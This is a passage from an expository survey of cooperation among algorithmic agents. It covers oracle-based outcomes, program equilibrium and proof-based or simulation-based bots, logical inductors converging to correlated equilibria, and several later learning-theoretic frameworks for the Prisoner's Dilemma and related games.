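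A commenter disputed the definition, arguing that every stratified improvement was also an ordinary Pareto improvement, so the new standard could only let more outcomes count as optimal. Diffractor replied, correctly, that some changes counted as improvements only under the new definition. In the jailer example, a move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation helps both prisoners and hurts the jailer, so it is a stratified improvement for the prisoners but not an ordinary Pareto improvement. The new definition is stricter in a different respect, because it forbids any change to players in unrelated games.

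A second theorem gives conditions under which an oracle exists that produces a given consistent outcome of a game. The theorem requires each player's strategy to vary continuously with the others' strategies. This excludes best response in Matching Pennies, which jumps from heads to tails. Diffractor thought the continuity requirement unrealistic but found an obstacle to dropping it.

Suppose player A flips a fair coin, and player B asks the oracle whether A outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The true probability is exactly 1/2, so the oracle may say yes with any probability s. If the answer is no, B plays move 3. If it is yes, B asks again, then plays move 1 after a second yes and move 2 after a no. Moves 1, 2 and 3 therefore have probabilities s², s(1 − s) and 1 − s.

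With s = 1, B always plays move 1. With s = 1/2, B plays its three moves with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. An even mixture of these two responses would be 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. To get 62.5% for move 1, s must be about 0.79, but then the other two moves have probabilities of about 16.6% and 20.9%. No oracle produces the mixture, so the set of B's possible responses lacks the convexity that Kakutani's theorem requires.

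This matters less for the elimination procedure, because the steering rules in Diffractor's proof already give a single response that varies continuously. Players can therefore reach the last cell without using anything the second theorem excludes.

### Programs that might play the game

The commenter who found the flaw hoped someone would design proof-based agents, in the style of FairBot, that could play the elimination game or something similar. Nobody appears to have published any. Later work on proof-based cooperation has mostly kept to the choice between cooperating and defecting. In one of the five designs in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, for instance, program A looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies B's, while B looks for a proof that A cooperates. *Pavlov Generalizes* notes that such programs are also limited to cooperating with programs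 of similar computing power.

Other researchers have gone back to simulation. The ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld introduced in 2019, cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two of them may simulate each other many levels deep, but eventually one cooperates outright and the chain ends. With the payoffs used here, a program that always defects gets 2ε on average against it, so neither player gains by switching to defection as long as ε is at most 1/2.

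Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that this program and FairBot cooperate with each other, although this program runs its opponent and FairBot searches for proofs. The grounded program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot has to be changed slightly to require only a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with high enough probability.

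With three players, a program that simulates both opponents starts two new simulations most of the time, each of those starts two more, and the process may never finish. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this, but Cooper and colleagues give a game where it fails. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can transfer 3 from one of them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If only player 2 defects, player 2 gets 11, or 8 if player 1 punishes the defection. To bring player 2 below the 6 from cooperating, player 3 has to defect as well, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

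Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs with some numbers deleted from the start of the sequence, so that their counts are lower and the simulations must end. The program can then respond to a history of moves, as in a repeated game. With this shared randomness, programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their threat point.

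Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can still match Tennenholtz's full result in games like this one, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. But Cooper and colleagues prove that they cannot do so in general. Exactly which equilibria they can reach is an open question.

In practice, people have used much cruder methods. In the AXRP episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between open-source programs in which many entrants searched the opponent's code for a string that declared an intention to cooperate.

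Program equilibrium and the elimination procedure could in principle work together. Program equilibrium adds the incentive to follow the plan that the procedure lacks, because the other players' programs punish anyone who departs from it. The procedure rules out wasteful outcomes, such as mutual defection, that program equilibrium allows. If both players protect themselves in round one, all nine possible final cells in the ten-piece Prisoner's Dilemma have midpoints worth more than 0 to each player. By Tennenholtz's theorem, a program equilibrium can support any of those midpoints. It could not support the four-cell outcome that gave player 2 a payoff of −1/4, because player 2 would do better by submitting a program that always defects.

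## Logical inductors and other learners in games, 2018 to 2026

The players discussed so far knew what the others would do because they could read the others' programs, consult an oracle or inspect one another's strategies. Players without such access have to learn to predict each other from experience. Diffractor studied one kind of learner in the other 2018 post, *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, which was online by June.

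### Prices for mathematical statements

Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced logical inductors in 2016. They wanted to describe good reasoning about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too long to work out, such as whether a distant binary digit of π is 1.

A logical inductor works like a betting market. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical statements, while a separate process proves more statements. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, so the price serves as a probability. The traders are fast computer programs that buy and sell based on the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can exploit them.

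This condition requires the price of "this digit is 1" to settle near 1/2 for certain distant binary digits of π, if no fast program can predict them better than chance. If the price stayed at 0.4, a trader could keep buying shares and earn an average of 0.1 on each. For the same reason, the prices are calibrated in the long run, so about 70% of the statements priced near 0.7 turn out to be true.

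Garrabrant and his co-authors also gave an algorithm that meets the condition. It simulates more and more traders and sets prices at which they cannot jointly make unlimited gains. The algorithm is far too slow to use, so results about logical inductors describe what idealized learners do in the long run.

### Choosing a move

Statements about what a program will do are mathematical statements too, so an agent can use an inductor to forecast both its opponent's move and its own. The agent evaluates each move by the payoff it expects given that it makes that move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let qC be the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the agent cooperates, which is the price of "we both cooperate" divided by the price of "I cooperate". Let qD be the same probability given that the agent defects. With the payoffs used here, the expected payoff is 2qC − 1 for cooperating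 and 2qD for defecting. The agent therefore cooperates only if qC − qD is more than 1/2, so it defects if its own move makes no difference to the forecast of its opponent's.

The division is unreliable when the agent never makes some move. If the price of "I cooperate" falls towards 0, the ratio can take almost any value, and the agent gets no experience that would correct it. The agent therefore explores by occasionally moving at random. It does so infinitely often but more and more rarely, so the share of days spent exploring tends to 0.

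### The 2018 convergence result

Diffractor considers finitely many players who play the same game every day. Each player has an inductor and picks the move with the highest expected payoff for that day alone. Diffractor asks how often each joint outcome occurs in the long run.

The answer involves correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint moves in which each player, told only their own move, has no reason to change it. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, both get 0, and if they crash, both get −10. Suppose a coin toss decides which driver is told to go straight and which is told to swerve. Each driver then knows what the other will do and would get less by disobeying, so both obey.

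Diffractor informally describes how two inductors could reach this arrangement without a coin. One inductor starts with a rich trader who pushes down the expected payoff of swerving on even-numbered days, and the other starts with a similar trader for odd-numbered days. Each player learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. The pattern probably outlasts the traders' money, because a player who explores by going straight on the wrong day crashes. No Nash equilibrium of the single game has these frequencies, because the players would randomize independently, and two drivers who each went straight half the time would then crash on a quarter of the days.

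The proof adapts one that Foster and Vohra published in 1997 for players who make calibrated forecasts:

1. Cut the space of possible forecasts into small cells. (The cells have blurred edges, because traders can respond to prices only in a continuous way.)
2. By calibration, on the days when player 1's forecast falls in a given cell, the actual frequencies come close to the forecasts in that cell.
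3. Except on a vanishing share of days, player 1 makes a move only when it is a best response to a forecast in the current cell.
4. Now take all the days on which player 1 made some move a. What the others did on those days is close to a weighted average of forecasts, and a was a best response to each of them.
5. A move that is a best response to each of several forecasts is also a best response to their average. So a was a best response to what the others did on those days, as correlated equilibrium requires.

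The same argument applies to every player, so any distribution the frequencies keep returning to is a correlated equilibrium. The argument does not show that the frequencies converge.

The fifth step assumes what Diffractor calls "no subjective dependencies", meaning that in the limit, a player's own move does not change that player's forecast of the others' moves. Without this assumption, the player compares move a under one forecast with move b under another, and can rank a above b even though b would have earned more against what the others did.

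When the assumption holds, these learners end at mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection is dominant, so a player told to cooperate would always gain by disobeying, and no correlated equilibrium gives cooperation any probability. The elimination procedure in *Distributed Cooperation*, by contrast, can never leave mutual defection as the last remaining outcome.

### When a player's own move changes the forecast

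Diffractor uses a version of Matching Pennies to show how the assumption can fail. Player 1 again wants the picks to match, but player 2 also gets a small payoff, ε, when both pick heads. Player 1 has a much stronger inductor and can work out which pick player 2 currently rates higher, but not when player 2 will explore.

Player 1 matches every deliberate pick, so player 2 gets ε from deliberately choosing heads and nothing from deliberately choosing tails. But when player 2 explores by picking tails, player 1 still picks heads and player 2 wins. If all of player 2's tails came from exploration, tails would seem an excellent choice, so player 2 would start choosing it deliberately and player 1 would match it. The expected payoff of tails therefore falls until it equals ε, when only a fraction ε of the tails are exploratory.

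Both players end up picking heads almost every day, which is not a correlated equilibrium because player 2 would do better with tails if player 1 picks heads. But player 2 forecasts that player 1 will pick tails with probability near 0 if player 2 picks heads, and near 1 − ε if player 2 picks tails.

A commenter asked whether Diffractor could prove the assumption in any non-trivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players. The post contains no such proof. Diffractor expected the assumption to hold for a player with roughly as much computing power as the others, or more.

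Symmetric players are an awkward case because two inductors that reason alike will tend to make the same move. A rough version of the Matching Pennies argument suggests how they might play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two near-copies always make the same deliberate choice but explore on different days. If they normally cooperate, a player who explores by defecting gets 2, so defection starts to seem better. But when they deliberately defect, they do so together and each gets 0. When half of all defections are deliberate, the expected payoff of defecting falls to 1, the same as for cooperating. Exploration is rare, so deliberate defection would be rare too, and the two would still cooperate on almost every day.

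If the players normally defect, a player who explores by cooperating gets −1, and neither player ever deliberately cooperates. Either habit, cooperating or defecting, could therefore persist. Diffractor's theorem does not cover the cooperative habit, in which qC is near 1 and qD is near 1/2.

### Rules designed to cooperate

In *Pavlov Generalizes* (2019), Demski discusses two rules that do not choose a best response. The first, NicerBot, estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate, and cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Two NicerBots therefore raise each other's probability of cooperating until both are certain to cooperate. NicerBot loses very little to a player who always defects, but it shares FairBot's weakness of cooperating even with a player who cooperates unconditionally.

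The second rule comes from Marden, Young and Pao and works in many games. Players see only their own payoffs, and each is either content or discontent. A content player repeats their last move, except for rare experiments, and usually becomes discontent if their payoff changes. A discontent player moves at random and becomes content with a probability that rises steeply with the latest payoff.

To see why this favours good outcomes, let e be the rate of experiments, and suppose that a discontent player with payoff u, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes content with probability e^(1 − u). The probability that two players become content together is then e^(2 − total payoff). If e is 0.001, and we again add 1 to the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and divide by 3, the probabilities are:

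| Outcome | Total payoff | Probability that both become content |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4/3 | 1 in 100 |
| One cooperates | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both defect | 2/3 | 1 in 10,000 |

Both players have to become content in the same round. If only one does, the other's random moves keep changing the content player's payoff, and that player soon becomes discontent again. When e is very small, the players spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff, which is always Pareto-optimal.

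Getting there can take an extremely long time. Suppose ten players have two moves each, and the best outcome gives each of them 2/3. With the same e, the chance that they hit on that outcome in a given round and all become content is about 1 in 10 trillion. Demski suggests experimenting more often in practice and accepting some bad outcomes. But an opponent can bully easily contented players into settling for low payoffs by making high ones seem impossible. If players are almost never content, others have no reason to offer them anything.

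### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what reward an untried move would have given. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two options. The first gives a reward of 1/2, and the second gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. Whenever an agent takes the first option, the second would seem to have given more, but an agent that takes the second gets 0.

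Their agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent has tested its recommendations, and the total by which the rewards fell short of the promises grows without limit.

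Oesterheld et al. construct such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The highest bidder picks the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of wealth, though a small allowance lets it bid again later. In the example above, the agent learns to take the certain 1/2.

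Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents playing a game can converge to outcome frequencies arbitrarily close to any that give each player more than their maximin payoff, the most that a player can guarantee with a single fixed move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the maximin payoff is 0, so the agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time, but they can also end up defecting almost all the time. The theorem guarantees only that each gets at least 0 on average.

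Cooperation is possible even though the agents care only about the current round, because the conditions do not specify when the tests take place. Suppose both agents cooperate except in rare test rounds, when both defect. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 2 then gets 0 in every test. Each agent can therefore reject it, although defecting in an ordinary round would have earned 2. If the agents tested at random and independently, most tests of defection would meet a cooperator and earn the promised 2. Oesterheld and co-authors contrast their agents with standard methods that minimize regret, the gap between what a player earned and what another move would have earned. Those methods always end in defection here.

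### Learners that expect to meet each other

A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy an opponent might use, and updates it after every round. The player can learn to predict an opponent if the prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the opponent's actual strategy positive probability. This is hard to arrange when everyone learns, because each player's best strategy depends on their prior. Adding one player's best strategy to the other players' priors changes their best strategies, which then have to be added to the first player's prior.

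In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor solve this by giving all players the same reflective oracle. They construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face. When such players repeat a known game, their play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the whole repeated game.

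The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria. Suppose each player cooperates until someone defects, and defects forever after that. With the payoffs used here, defecting earns 2 once and then nothing, while cooperating earns 1 every round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. But a player whose prior gives a high probability that the opponent will defect in round 10 may do best to defect in round 9. Players also defect if they care almost only about the current round. Wyeth and co-authors also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share one oracle, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

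Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop the assumption that a player's own move gives no information about the other players. Their agents forecast their own moves along with everyone else's, and treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. The main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that do not know they are identical and care only about the current round. Each agent assigns prior probability α to the other being an exact copy, and the remaining 1 − α to the other's strategy being drawn independently from a range of possible strategies.

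If α is below 1/2, the agents begin by defecting. Each round of mutual defection is evidence that they are copies, since a copy was certain to make the same move and an independent player was not. Let m be the prior probability that an independent player would have defected in every round so far. The probability of facing a copy is then

α / (α + (1 − α)m).

A copy always makes the same move as the agent, while an independent player's move does not depend on the agent's. So qC − qD equals this probability. The agent starts to cooperate when this difference exceeds 1/2, which happens when α > m/(1 + m). If α is 10%, both agents switch to cooperation as soon as m falls below 1/9 and cooperate from then on. But if strategies that would defect forever make up at least 1/9 of the prior for independent players, m never falls below 1/9 and the agents never cooperate.

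The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α because simpler worlds deserve more probability, and the description of a world with two identical agents is about half as long as that of a world with two different agents of similar complexity. Demski has been more doubtful of such reasoning. Discussing the dinner appointment described earlier, Demski noted that different priors imply different correlations between the players, and saw no reason for learners to converge on the helpful ones.

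The cooperation is also fragile. Two identical agents that never randomize always make the same move. If they explored independently, their moves would differ in some round, and that one round would prove that they were not copies.

Meulemans and co-authors prove that their agents, given a grain of truth, come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium" in repeated games with known payoffs. In such an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs match what happens. Meulemans and co-authors distinguish this from correlated equilibrium, in which a player considering a different move assumes that the others will carry on as before. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can be subjective embedded equilibria.

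If the agents also have to learn the payoffs, any deterministic strategies in any game form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs, so the concept excludes almost nothing. For example, an agent might believe that any change of strategy would be disastrous, and so never try one and learn otherwise. Meulemans and co-authors recommend more active exploration. In their Prisoner's Dilemma example, however, agents that explored independently would learn that defecting alone yields a payoff of 2.
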